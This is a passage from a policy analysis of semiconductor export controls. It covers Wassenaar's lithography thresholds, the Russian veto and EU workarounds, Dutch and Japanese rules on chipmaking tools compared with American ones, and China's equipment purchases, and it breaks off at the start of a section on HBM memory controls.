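Wassenaar had some real results for chips before 2022. The most important was its lithography entry, which covers any wafer-printing machine that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so every EUV machine is on the list. Other optical machines are on it only if the smallest feature they can print, by a set formula, is 45 nanometres or less:

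smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and Wassenaar fixes K at 0.35 to represent how well a factory uses its machine. The best immersion DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, so their calculated resolution is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, which is 5 nanometres above the 45-nanometre threshold for control. If K were 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure, the result would be about 36 nanometres and the same machines would need a licence wherever the Wassenaar list applies. Wassenaar therefore gave the Dutch government a shared basis for requiring licences for EUV machines but not for immersion ones, which the government later had to control through national rules.

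Meyers (2020) reported in *Wassenaar Nations Set New Export Controls* that the members, including Russia, agreed unanimously in December 2019 to add lithography equipment and technology to the control list, along with technology for producing the substrates of high-end chips. In the American version of these entries, BIS controlled software for designing EUV masks (the patterned plates that carry a circuit's design) and know-how for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre production. Few firms sold these narrow items, and no member stood to lose much trade.

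The December 2021 agreement on design software followed the same pattern. It covers software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Chipmakers need this structure for their newest processes, at around 3 nanometres and below. Software for the previous type, the FinFET, stayed off the list, although Nvidia's H200 and most AI chips in use are built from FinFETs. Members controlled software for the next generation before Chinese firms depended on it and left software for the existing one uncontrolled. The United States briefly restricted design software more broadly in 2025, without the other members.

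### What stalled after the invasion of Ukraine

Two months after the agreement on design software, Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia has no leading firm in any layer of AI hardware, yet it can block any new entry on the control list. It reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technologies. In March 2023 the Netherlands said it would propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, but the Dutch trade minister thought consensus unlikely and warned that Russia might block that too. In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission blames Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the regimes agreed in 2024.

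Members still agreed some changes to the control list, including controls on supersonic flight technology in 2022 and on some high-performance electronics in 2023. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that they no longer considered militarily significant. The statement does not mention chips or chipmaking tools. South Korea has chaired the plenary since January 2026, and the next meeting is due in Vienna in December.

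Russia may not be the only reason Wassenaar is slow to add new controls. Members had been discussing some emerging technologies for several years without agreeing, and SIPRI notes that additions to the control lists are often slow even when nobody vetoes them. American interest has fallen as well. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

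Russia's veto seems to have held back an agreement on which items to control that was otherwise within reach. As rough evidence, most of the other members largely adopted the blocked controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printing once they acted without Russia, using technical work done in Wassenaar. The veto was not holding back a similar agreement on licences, because members had given up trying to make one in 1996.

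### Removing or bypassing Russia

"Wassenaar minus one" is the usual name for proposals to carry on without Russia. Expelling Russia is the simplest version in theory, but Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and all 42 members, including Russia, would have to agree. Moscow has no reason to leave, since CSIS reports that it values the status of membership and being able to keep Wassenaar from being turned against it. If Russia were expelled, some other members might leave in sympathy. Even if only Russia left, each of the remaining 41 members would still make its own licensing decisions.

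In 2024 members took a less drastic step and added similar items to their national control lists. France did so in February, the United Kingdom in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States followed within days of one another in September, and Norway in October. CSIS quotes Japan as aiming to supplement Wassenaar, and Norway as arguing that a control works only if as many countries as possible adopt it.

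National lists fit badly with the EU's single market. Most dual-use goods move freely inside it, so a buyer could have a tool sent from a country that controls it to one that doesn't, and export it from there. Under the EU regulation, a member state may require a licence for an item on another's national list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains, but it does not have to. More than half the member states have controls beyond the common EU list, and the Commission has warned of a patchwork that invites "forum shopping". A national list binds the exporters of the state that writes it, but that state can still approve every application, and its neighbours need not act.

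The United States tried to coordinate these parallel lists. On 6 September 2024, BIS introduced controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around technology and 3D printing, along with a licence exception for countries that had equivalent controls. An American firm can ship a covered item to a qualifying country without a licence, but needs one to ship it elsewhere. The exception rewards countries with easier trade for controlling the same items as the United States.

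By CSIS's count, the exception initially covered 11 countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 technologies, although not every country qualified for each technology. It left out South Korea and Taiwan, the two governments that matter most for memory and packaging. Some experts see this kind of exception as the future of export controls because it needs neither a treaty nor a vote. However, a partner qualifies by controlling the same items and does not have to promise to refuse Chinese orders. Washington made the rule unilaterally and can withdraw it without its partners' agreement.

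### The EU's 500 series

Except for cybersurveillance tools, the European Commission can add items to the EU's common control list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). A Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement therefore also stopped an EU-wide control. In May 2024, EU trade ministers agreed to look for a way to put vetoed items into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

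In 2025 the EU member states found a way to control extra items without a new law. On 23 May they told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control those items. The Commission reasoned that these were commitments made by regime members, even though the regime itself had not adopted them, and added the items to the EU list that September. The member states' wording is a little strained, since Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar, but neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped the change.

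Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the 2025 update was the first time the EU had listed emerging technologies that the multilateral regimes had not agreed to control. The new entries have numbers in the 500s, such as 3B501 for chipmaking equipment, so exporters can recognize them, much as the 99 in 3B993 identifies an American control. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) reports that the additions include some advanced computing chips and machines for lithography, etching and depositing layers one atom thick.

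The Commission made another such update in 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the customs software company AEB, lists equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for making EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists chips that contain one or more digital processing units. The Commission made both updates through the annual procedure that the EU uses for ordinary Wassenaar decisions.

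The EU regulation has more legal force than any of the other substitutes. It applies directly in all 27 member states, so an exporter can no longer avoid the licence requirement by shipping from a different EU country. National officials still decide whether to grant each licence. They must consult another member state before approving a sale it has recently refused, but they can then approve the sale anyway.

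The detour took more than two and a half years, from the Dutch announcement in March 2023 to the first EU-wide entries in November 2025. The Commission acted after every member state had accepted the commitments, so the EU has probably replaced a Russian veto with 27 possible vetoes of its own. These governments have far more in common with one another than with Moscow, but Hungary, the Netherlands and Germany have different interests in trade with China. The Commission planned to open a consultation on its export control policy in July 2026 (Yang 2026, *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review*).

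### Pax Silica and the case for a smaller club

Pax Silica is a declaration on secure supply chains for AI that the United States launched with partner governments in Washington in December 2025. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign, while the Netherlands attended without signing. It brings together governments with a stake in minerals, energy and data centres as well as chips, and commits them to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology. It is a political statement with no control list, no procedure for reviewing exports and no binding effect on export licences. Its value for export controls depends on whether the signatories use these contacts to negotiate a more specific agreement.

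Just Security's proposal is closer to CoCom. It would bring together the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, starting with chipmaking equipment and later covering the rest of the supply chain. Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, it would include Taiwan and exclude Russia, and its members would be close to the group of states whose cooperation is needed at each layer. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the STRIDE Act, a bill that would require the State Department to seek shared objectives with allies on export controls. Other governments would have no obligations until they agreed to them.

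According to CSIS, European governments are wary of a club whose obvious purpose is to restrict China, because Beijing could retaliate against their trade. Many countries also base their own laws on Wassenaar's lists and could not easily do without them. This is the easiest objection to meet, since a small club could add to Wassenaar without replacing it. The existing regimes have some legitimacy because they apply the same rules to every destination, and SIPRI fears that controls aimed at particular states will also weaken support for the regimes' work on nuclear, chemical and missile technology. It adds that proposals for alternatives have gained little support so far.

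Governments can move quickly outside the regimes when they agree on the aim. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 37 countries committed to controls on Russia and Belarus substantially similar to America's. The United States exempted those countries from its new foreign direct product rules and adopted a policy of denying licences for its own exports. Even so, the lists differed. Casey cites a 2022 study which found that, of the product categories sanctioned by the EU or the United States, only about half were sanctioned by both, while 31 per cent were restricted by the EU alone and 19 per cent by the United States alone. Those governments were reacting to a war in Europe, and they agree much less about Chinese chip factories.

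A small regime could go beyond Wassenaar by restoring one of CoCom's two powers over licences, the veto or the no-undercut rule. Just Security calls for harmonised licensing policies but proposes neither. Either power would limit Washington as well as its partners. Under a veto, the United States would have needed consent from the Dutch government, among others, to license H200 sales to China in January 2026, while it was asking the Netherlands to stop ASML's sales there. American officials would probably resist that, given how often they asked CoCom for exceptions. Washington has instead sought limits on Dutch and Japanese tool sales through direct talks, where it does not have to negotiate over its own licences.

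## Negotiating side agreements on chipmaking tools

The direct talks began with EUV machines, and the first result needed no new law because EUV lithography was already on the Wassenaar control list and therefore on the EU's. ASML had to get a Dutch licence before it could ship a machine to China. It held one for a Chinese customer in 2018, but the licence expired in 2019 before the machine was delivered, and the Dutch government did not renew it. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 CSIS study by Allen and Goldston, states that the first Trump administration had reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders by showing them classified intelligence on the dangers of China acquiring the technology.

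In an internal memo from October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to have to defend itself against advanced weapons one day. The ministry also noted an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, which it called the Netherlands' most important strategic security partner.

EUV was an easy case because only one firm in one country made the machines, exporting them already required a licence, and no Chinese factory had one that needed parts or repairs. Immersion DUV was harder because Nikon made the machines as well as ASML, Wassenaar's formula left them off the control list, and Chinese factories already ran large numbers of them.

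### An understanding that nobody published

In October 2022 the United States acted alone, imposing rules that covered much more than a list of machines. American firms needed a licence to supply almost anything to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, which BIS defined as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with 128 or more layers. Americans also needed a licence to help such a factory in person, even if they brought no American goods. A US official told Reuters that the rules would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

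Officials from the three governments met in Washington in January 2023 and reportedly agreed to restrict sales to China of lithography tools above certain performance thresholds, but they did not publish the terms. Analysts at CSIS inferred the terms from public hints, and revised their account in *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* after both allies gave more details that March. The secrecy probably suited Japan and the Netherlands, which could present their rules as national decisions aimed at no one in particular. It also left the three governments with no common text to follow, and outsiders couldn't check whether each had done what it promised.

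In February 2023, Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official who had run export administration, told a Senate committee that he expected the deal to leave Dutch and Japanese citizens free to support advanced chipmaking in China. He also expected that neither ally would adopt anything like the Entity List or restrict supplies to the Chinese firms that were trying to build their own chipmaking tools. Allied companies could therefore go on selling goods and services that their American competitors could not. The rules that followed largely matched his predictions. The Dutch government adopted a licence requirement for every destination outside the EU, although Just Security describes the deal as a countrywide ban on the most advanced immersion machines.

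### Japan's 23 items and the Dutch list

Japan announced in March 2023 that it would require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that none of the multilateral regimes covered, and the requirement took effect in July. The trade ministry, METI, relied on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. The law lets the government act alone if an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security", so Japan could add the 23 types to an existing list without passing a new law. It added scanning electron microscopes and gate-all-around technology in September 2024, and in January 2025 it announced plans for another 21 items, including more chipmaking tools.

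The Dutch government published its rule in the national gazette on 30 June 2023 (Staatscourant, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2023). Exporters of the listed equipment need the trade minister's permission to send it out of the EU. They apply through customs and must name the recipient, end user and final destination. Officials may also ask for the sales contract.

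The lithography entry covers machines that meet two tests. The smallest feature a machine can print must be 45 nanometres or less, as under Wassenaar, but the Dutch government calculates that size with a K factor of 0.25 instead of 0.35, which puts the best immersion machines under the limit. The machine must also have an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay matters because the repeated exposures in multi-patterning have to line up.

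The second test let through the machines that Chinese factories were buying most. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the roughly 90 immersion machines that went to China in 2024 belonged to ASML's NXT:1980 series, which has an overlay just above 1.50 nanometres. The United States dealt with these machines itself through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Normally a foreign-made item falls under US export law only if its share of controlled American content exceeds the de minimis threshold. BIS cut that threshold to zero for immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres going to advanced Chinese factories, so any American part would be enough. It exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself.

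The Hague took up that offer almost ten months later. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, the same band. Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* reports that ASML would have to apply to the Dutch government to sell the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML called this a "technical change" that harmonised the two systems and expected no effect on its finances, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands expands chip equipment controls* (2024). ASML was already complying with the American rule, so the change mainly moved the licensing decision from Washington to The Hague.

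The Dutch government widened the list again in January 2025, in the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025). It added inspection and measuring equipment, more deposition and cleaning tools, and software that corrects the patterns on DUV masks. The inspection controls took effect on 1 April 2025, according to the gazette, although the American Enterprise Institute dates them to September 2024. The new list also covers any upgrade that raises a controlled machine's output by 1 per cent or more.

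| Dutch rule | Took effect | Notice | Main additions | Licence applications expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 63 days | Immersion machines with overlay up to 1.50 nm; some deposition tools | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
| 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | 1 day | Immersion machines with overlay of 1.50–2.40 nm | 9 at first, then 5 a year |
| 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | 76 days | Inspection, cleaning and deposition tools; mask software; output upgrades | No estimate |
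| 24 November 2025 | 15 November 2025, backdated | None | None; several items moved to the EU list | No change |

The last rule in the table, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), followed the EU's decision to list items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar. Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less now fall under 3B501 on the EU's common list, so every member state has to control them. The NXT:1980 class stayed on the Dutch national list. The EU's November 2026 update covers equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, which had been on the Dutch list, so more of that list appears to be moving to the EU's.

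### The three systems side by side

The 2023 understanding brought the three lists of machines fairly close together. It did much less for the other parts of alignment.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation; Strategic Goods Decree; Strategic Services Act since April 2025 | Articles 25 and 48 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
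| Items | Listed tools, plus almost any item for advanced chipmaking in China | Listed tools and their specially designed parts, software and technology | 23 types of tool, with additions in 2024 and 2025 |
| Buyers and destinations | China and other arms-embargoed countries; Entity List | Every destination outside the EU; no end-user list | No named target country; end-user list for weapons risks |
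| Licensing policy | Generally a presumption of denial for advanced chipmaking | Case by case | No presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Americans need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China | Parts, software and know-how for listed tools, but not labour | Listed technology; labour only for weapons uses |
| Timing of main rules | October 2022, November 2023, December 2024 | September 2023, September 2024, April 2025 | July 2023, with additions from September 2024 |
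| Powers it lacks | Direct authority over foreign firms, so it relies on American content or technology | End-user list; controls on one country; reach over goods made abroad | End-user list for chipmakers; controls on one country; reach over goods made abroad |

The Japanese and Dutch rules apply worldwide and do not mention China, so on paper they are broader than the American ones, which name the countries they cover. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS extended its tool controls in October 2023 from China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. In practice, though, an allied official can approve a sale to a Chinese factory, while an American official starts from a presumption of denial. According to a July 2023 Reuters report cited by Allen and Goldston, Japan would not presume denial.

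### How much allied law allows

Allen and Goldston examined whether this gap came from weak laws or a lack of political will. They compared the United States, the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China on four kinds of export control. List-based controls cover named goods, and end-user controls cover named buyers. End-use controls cover ordinary goods if the buyer means to use them for a forbidden purpose. Services controls cover what a country's people and firms do, even when no controlled goods change hands. For each kind, Allen and Goldston asked whether a government could use it outside the multilateral regimes, against a single country, and for goods made abroad.

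All the allies could add goods to their own control lists, but they had few other powers. The EU and its member states have no end-user list for exports, so they can single out a company only through sanctions, which all the member states must approve. German officials told the researchers that targeting a single country would also require sanctions. Japan does keep an end-user list, to which it added 42 entities in January 2025, but it is for buyers involved with weapons. Allied end-use and services controls are also mostly limited to weapons. China has passed at least five economic security laws since 2020, and its export controls now include versions of several American tools, such as control over goods made abroad.

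The study gives a Japanese example of controls without that reach. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis, Japanese firms legally moved production of those chemicals to their Korean subsidiaries, where the licence requirement did not apply. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could in principle do the same with parts made in a third country, though moving a chemical line is far easier than moving the assembly of a lithography machine.

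Allen and Goldston conclude that legal constraints cannot fully explain the delays, since Japan and the Netherlands used powers they already had. They leave open whether poor American diplomacy or Japanese and Dutch reluctance mattered more. The timing of the Dutch rules supports their conclusion about the law, because the minister extended the controls in September 2024 with one day's notice under a 2008 decree. He could have done so the day after the American rule took effect.

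The servicing gap also arises partly from how governments interpret their rules. BIS restricted Americans' work in Chinese factories by deciding that help with advanced chipmaking "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, which an existing rule already covered. Allied governments have similar rules on services connected with such weapons, but they do not think the rules cover chipmaking. They could change that interpretation without new legislation, although a European court might be less willing than an American one to accept that every repair of a machine for 14-nanometre chips supports weapons of mass destruction.

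Germany has also tightened its export controls without a formal deal. In July 2024 it added equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching to its national control list, and officials told Allen and Goldston that the aim was to match the American controls. American officials had reportedly asked Berlin that spring to block shipments to China of the optical components that Zeiss makes for advanced chip production, but the government was more reluctant to do that.

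### One machine, two parts and a visit

The differences are clearest in the case of a single customer. Suppose a Chinese company wants an immersion machine of the NXT:1980 class, then a spare part for it, and then an engineer to repair it. The machine could go to either a restricted factory, which makes 7-nanometre chips and is on the US Entity List, or an unlisted one, which makes 28-nanometre chips for cars. The table assumes that ASML or Nikon ships the machine, that each country's own firms supply the part and the engineer, and that nobody involved is connected with weapons.

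| Delivery | Factory | US law | Dutch law | Japanese law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machine | Restricted | Leaves the licence to an ally that controls the machine | Licence | Licence if on the list |
| | Unlisted | No licence | Licence | Licence if on the list |
| Specially designed part | Restricted | Licence | Licence | Licence if on the list |
| | Unlisted | Licence | Licence | Licence if on the list |
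| Ordinary part, such as a standard pump | Restricted | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| | Unlisted | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Engineer's visit | Restricted | Licence | Only for know-how beyond basic repair | Only for listed technology |
| | Unlisted | Only for controlled technology | Only for know-how beyond basic repair | Only for listed technology |

Dutch law requires ASML to get a licence for the machine whichever factory it is going to, and the ministry has to decide whether it believes the buyer. According to the rule's explanatory note, its purpose is to let officials check in advance who will use the equipment and for what. The Netherlands can therefore treat buyers differently without an end-user list, as long as the goods need a licence.

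An American supplier needs a licence to send even a standard pump to a restricted factory, because the Entity List can cover every item under US jurisdiction. A Dutch supplier of a similar pump needs no licence, because the pump is not on any control list and the Netherlands has no list of restricted buyers. The same gap lets Chinese toolmakers buy unlisted components from allied suppliers for their own machines.

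The Dutch rule has covered specially designed parts since 2023. The government did not mention servicing when it extended the controls, but it later clarified that spare parts and software updates for restricted machines need a licence, according to Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*. Parts for machines with an overlay above 2.40 nanometres still do not need one.

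Whether an engineer's visit needs a licence depends on what the engineer knows and passes on. Dutch law covers the technology necessary for the "use" of an immersion machine, which would seem to include repair. But since September 2024 the Dutch list has also applied the EU's general notes, which, like Wassenaar's, exempt basic repair know-how. An ASML engineer can probably replace a worn component at a restricted factory without a licence for the work, provided the component itself had one. An engineer who teaches the factory's staff to improve the overlay would probably need a licence. An American engineer sent by an American toolmaker would need one for either job. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a law firm's commentary by Payne and Sivakumar, adds that BIS now examines servicing and software support as well as tool sales.

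Outsiders cannot tell how far the Dutch government uses its power over parts, because the ministry does not publish enough about individual decisions. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines in China and supply them with parts. Yet the MATCH Act's supporters and opponents both assume that servicing continues, and Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* that the bill would stop it. Most likely, the ministry refuses some licences and grants others.

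The unlisted factory creates another problem if it belongs to the same group as the restricted one. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, explains that Chinese groups could order equipment through an unlisted factory that made older chips and then put the equipment to a different use within the group. BIS tried to close this route in September 2025 with a rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed group's unlisted subsidiaries can still buy from American firms without a licence unless one is required for another reason.

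BIS can also restrict sales to a single buyer by writing to its suppliers. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA restricting their sales to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to FDD (2026), the think tank linked to FDD Action. These "as-informed" letters take effect without a new public rule. The Dutch and Japanese governments have no close equivalent for chipmaking, because their controls on unlisted goods are limited to weapons and military uses. Tokyo Electron could therefore fill an order for an unlisted tool that Lam had to turn down. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have American diplomats ask allies for countrywide controls and for licence requirements for servicing at key Chinese factories, the two things the 2023 understanding most plainly lacks.

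### What China bought in the meantime

Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023. Japan's took effect four months later and the Netherlands' six months later. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up 72 per cent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to Chinese customs data that the Financial Times analysed and Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

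Stockpiling probably explains much of that increase. But the figures include tools that no government planned to control, and Chinese firms were also building many factories for older chips. The 2022 months came before the American rules, so the increase also includes orders that moved from American suppliers to Dutch and Japanese ones. Such backfilling hurts American firms but adds nothing to what Chinese factories can make. Customs data alone cannot separate backfilling from stockpiling.

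China kept buying large amounts of chipmaking equipment after the rules took effect. About half of Japan's exports of such equipment went there in the first three quarters of 2024. ASML sold China nearly $12 billion of equipment that year, including about 90 immersion machines that the American Enterprise Institute values at $5 billion to $7 billion. Many of these sales were legal under the overlay threshold the three governments had settled on, and Dutch licences granted before September 2024 remained valid until they expired.

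Notice periods affect how much buyers can stockpile before new controls take effect. The one-day notice in September 2024 gave Chinese firms almost no time to order machines. The government gave the industry 76 days to prepare for the 2025 additions, which left time for a late rush of orders for inspection tools. But short notice can hurt suppliers, who may find that equipment they have already built for a customer now needs a licence.

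The American Enterprise Institute expects China's several hundred immersion machines to be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that carries one chip's circuit. A rough calculation suggests this target would use only a small part of the fleet, assuming that a wafer holds 80 large dies and that one in five works, the lowest yield the institute cites for SMIC's 5-nanometre process.

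- Each wafer gives 16 good dies, so 1.6 million dies need 100,000 wafers.
- A 7-nanometre chip has about a dozen critical layers. If each one needs four exposures, that makes 48 exposures per wafer, or 4.8 million in total.
- At half of a machine's theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year, four machines could do the work.

The estimate leaves out the less demanding layers, some of which also need immersion machines, and it assumes that SMIC can devote whole machines to Huawei. Even if the true number is five times higher, Huawei's chips would need about 20 machines, fewer than a quarter of those China bought in 2024. SMIC's yields and Huawei's supply of HBM are therefore more likely than the number of lithography machines to limit output this year. The institute estimates that China still has only 1 to 2 per cent of the chipmaking capacity of the American-led supply chain, so the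 controls have kept its total output small.

This weakens the case for treating new machine sales as the most urgent gap. If Chinese factories already have many more machines than Huawei's chips require, a complete ban on further sales would mainly limit growth in later years. A ban on parts and repairs would affect the existing machines sooner, but it would be the hardest measure to get from the Netherlands, where ordinary parts and routine repairs mostly fall outside the law.

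### Why the allies kept their rules narrower

Part of the reason is legal. Article 9 of the EU regulation allows a member state to add its own controls only for public security or human rights. The Dutch government therefore has to link each machine to a military danger. In its explanatory notes, it writes that the chips in question "can make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications" (English version quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2023), and it describes the licence requirement as proportionate. Controls on a tool for making car chips are harder to justify on those grounds, and keeping an American lead in AI is not one of them. The 2023 note leaves some room for broader justifications, because it also refers to long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

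The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave military reasons too, but it could then apply its controls to a whole country and presume denial of license applications, whereas Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, promised to weigh every application. In April 2023 she called Dutch policy "country-neutral" and said that officials would consider the product, its use, the end user and the destination. Her successor, Reinette Klever, told exporters in 2024 that the government had acted in a careful and targeted way (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The 2025 announcement stressed that the additions covered "only a very limited number of technologies and goods" (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025).

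The Dutch and Japanese governments also had commercial reasons for caution. After the American update of 2023, members of the Dutch parliament complained that the Netherlands was throwing away its "economic jewels". Park notes that some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried that following the United States would provoke China and hurt firms with many Chinese customers. When Yasutoshi Nishimura, the Japanese trade minister, announced the 23 items, he said the government did not have "one particular country in mind". Few observers took that literally, but it gave China less reason to retaliate against Japan alone.

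China objected despite the neutral wording, though the wording may have softened its response. As the Dutch drew closer to the American position, China's ambassador in The Hague warned that his country "won't just swallow this." After the September 2024 extension, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries to preserve its global hegemony. In January 2025 the ministry said, in response to Japan's planned additions, that certain countries had stretched the idea of national security to suppress the Chinese chip industry, and it reserved the right to take countermeasures.

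Dutch ministers have also been defending their right to decide. The Dutch and American governments each gained something from the 2024 bargain over the NXT:1980 class, which probably explains why the Dutch rule uses the same overlay band as the American one.

The Netherlands continued to cooperate on these terms in 2026. On 23 June Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington, six months after the Dutch had attended its launch without signing. During the same visit he lobbied against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". By then he objected both to the bill's scope, which he said went "far, far too far", and to any American claim over Dutch exports.

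## Controlling memory, packaging and design software without a side agreement

The 2023 understanding covered chipmaking tools. For memory, packaging and design software, the United States has mostly applied its own export law to foreign firms, including Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, TSMC in Taiwan and the German-owned Siemens EDA. BIS can do this within weeks because no other government has to change its law. The method works only while those firms need American technology, and it leaves their governments with less control over their own exports.

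### How American law reaches goods made abroad

American export law applies to American goods wherever they are. If a dealer in Malaysia resells a machine made in California to China, the sale can need a US licence, just as a direct shipment would. Two more rules extend US authority to goods that foreign firms make.

Under the de minimis rule, American export controls cover a foreign product if its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The threshold is usually 25 per cent for sales to China and 10 per cent for embargoed countries such as Iran, but BIS cut it to zero for some immersion lithography machines in 2023. The calculation counts only American parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination. If a South Korean firm sells China a $20 million machine with $3 million of such parts, the share is 15 per cent, so this rule does not cover the machine.

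The foreign direct product rule depends on how an item was made, regardless of its value. It covers items produced directly with specified American technology or software, and items made in a plant that is a product of such technology. The rule can cover a plant's output even if only one "major component" of the plant is such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one American etching machine can bring a South Korean factory's output under US law.

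BIS limits each version of the rule to particular items and to particular destinations or buyers, so it does not claim authority over every chip that such factories make. In 2020 it wrote a version for Huawei, which stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and in October 2022 it added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more for chipmaking tools. One covers the most advanced tools going to Macau or to countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The other covers a wider range of tools going to firms marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List. BIS initially gave 16 entities this mark, according to its slides.

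The 2024 rule also covers a tool that merely contains a chip from a plant with American equipment. BIS reasoned that American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters should presume every chip came from a factory that uses them. BIS also cut the de minimis threshold to zero for many tools that contain an American chip. Allen and Goldston conclude that the United States now treats effectively all chips as American for this purpose.

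The exporter must also know, or have reason to know, where the item is going. BIS therefore publishes "red flags", warning signs that a firm has to resolve before it ships, and added eight in December 2024. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips. Another is a factory building physically connected to an advanced one. Suri describes Chinese firms using such "wafer bridges" to split advanced production between buildings and get around controls on individual factories.

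An item that meets all these tests may still not need a licence. For some chipmaking tools, BIS waives the requirement if the item ships from a country on a special list or one with equivalent controls. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) called these exclusions "highly complex". Under them, the ally's licensing office decides, as it did under the 2023 exemption for immersion machines.

BIS can also permit sales to a named plant. Under the Validated End-User programme, which dates from 2007, an approved site in a country such as China can receive specified American items without its suppliers applying for a licence each time. In December 2024 BIS created a narrower permission for Chinese factories that are on the Entity List but make only older chips. A supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the factory is not making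 advanced chips. Only one Chinese entity qualified at first.

### The memory control, tested on one stack

The December 2024 package included the first American control on HBM as a product in its own right. It covers a stack whose memory bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or package

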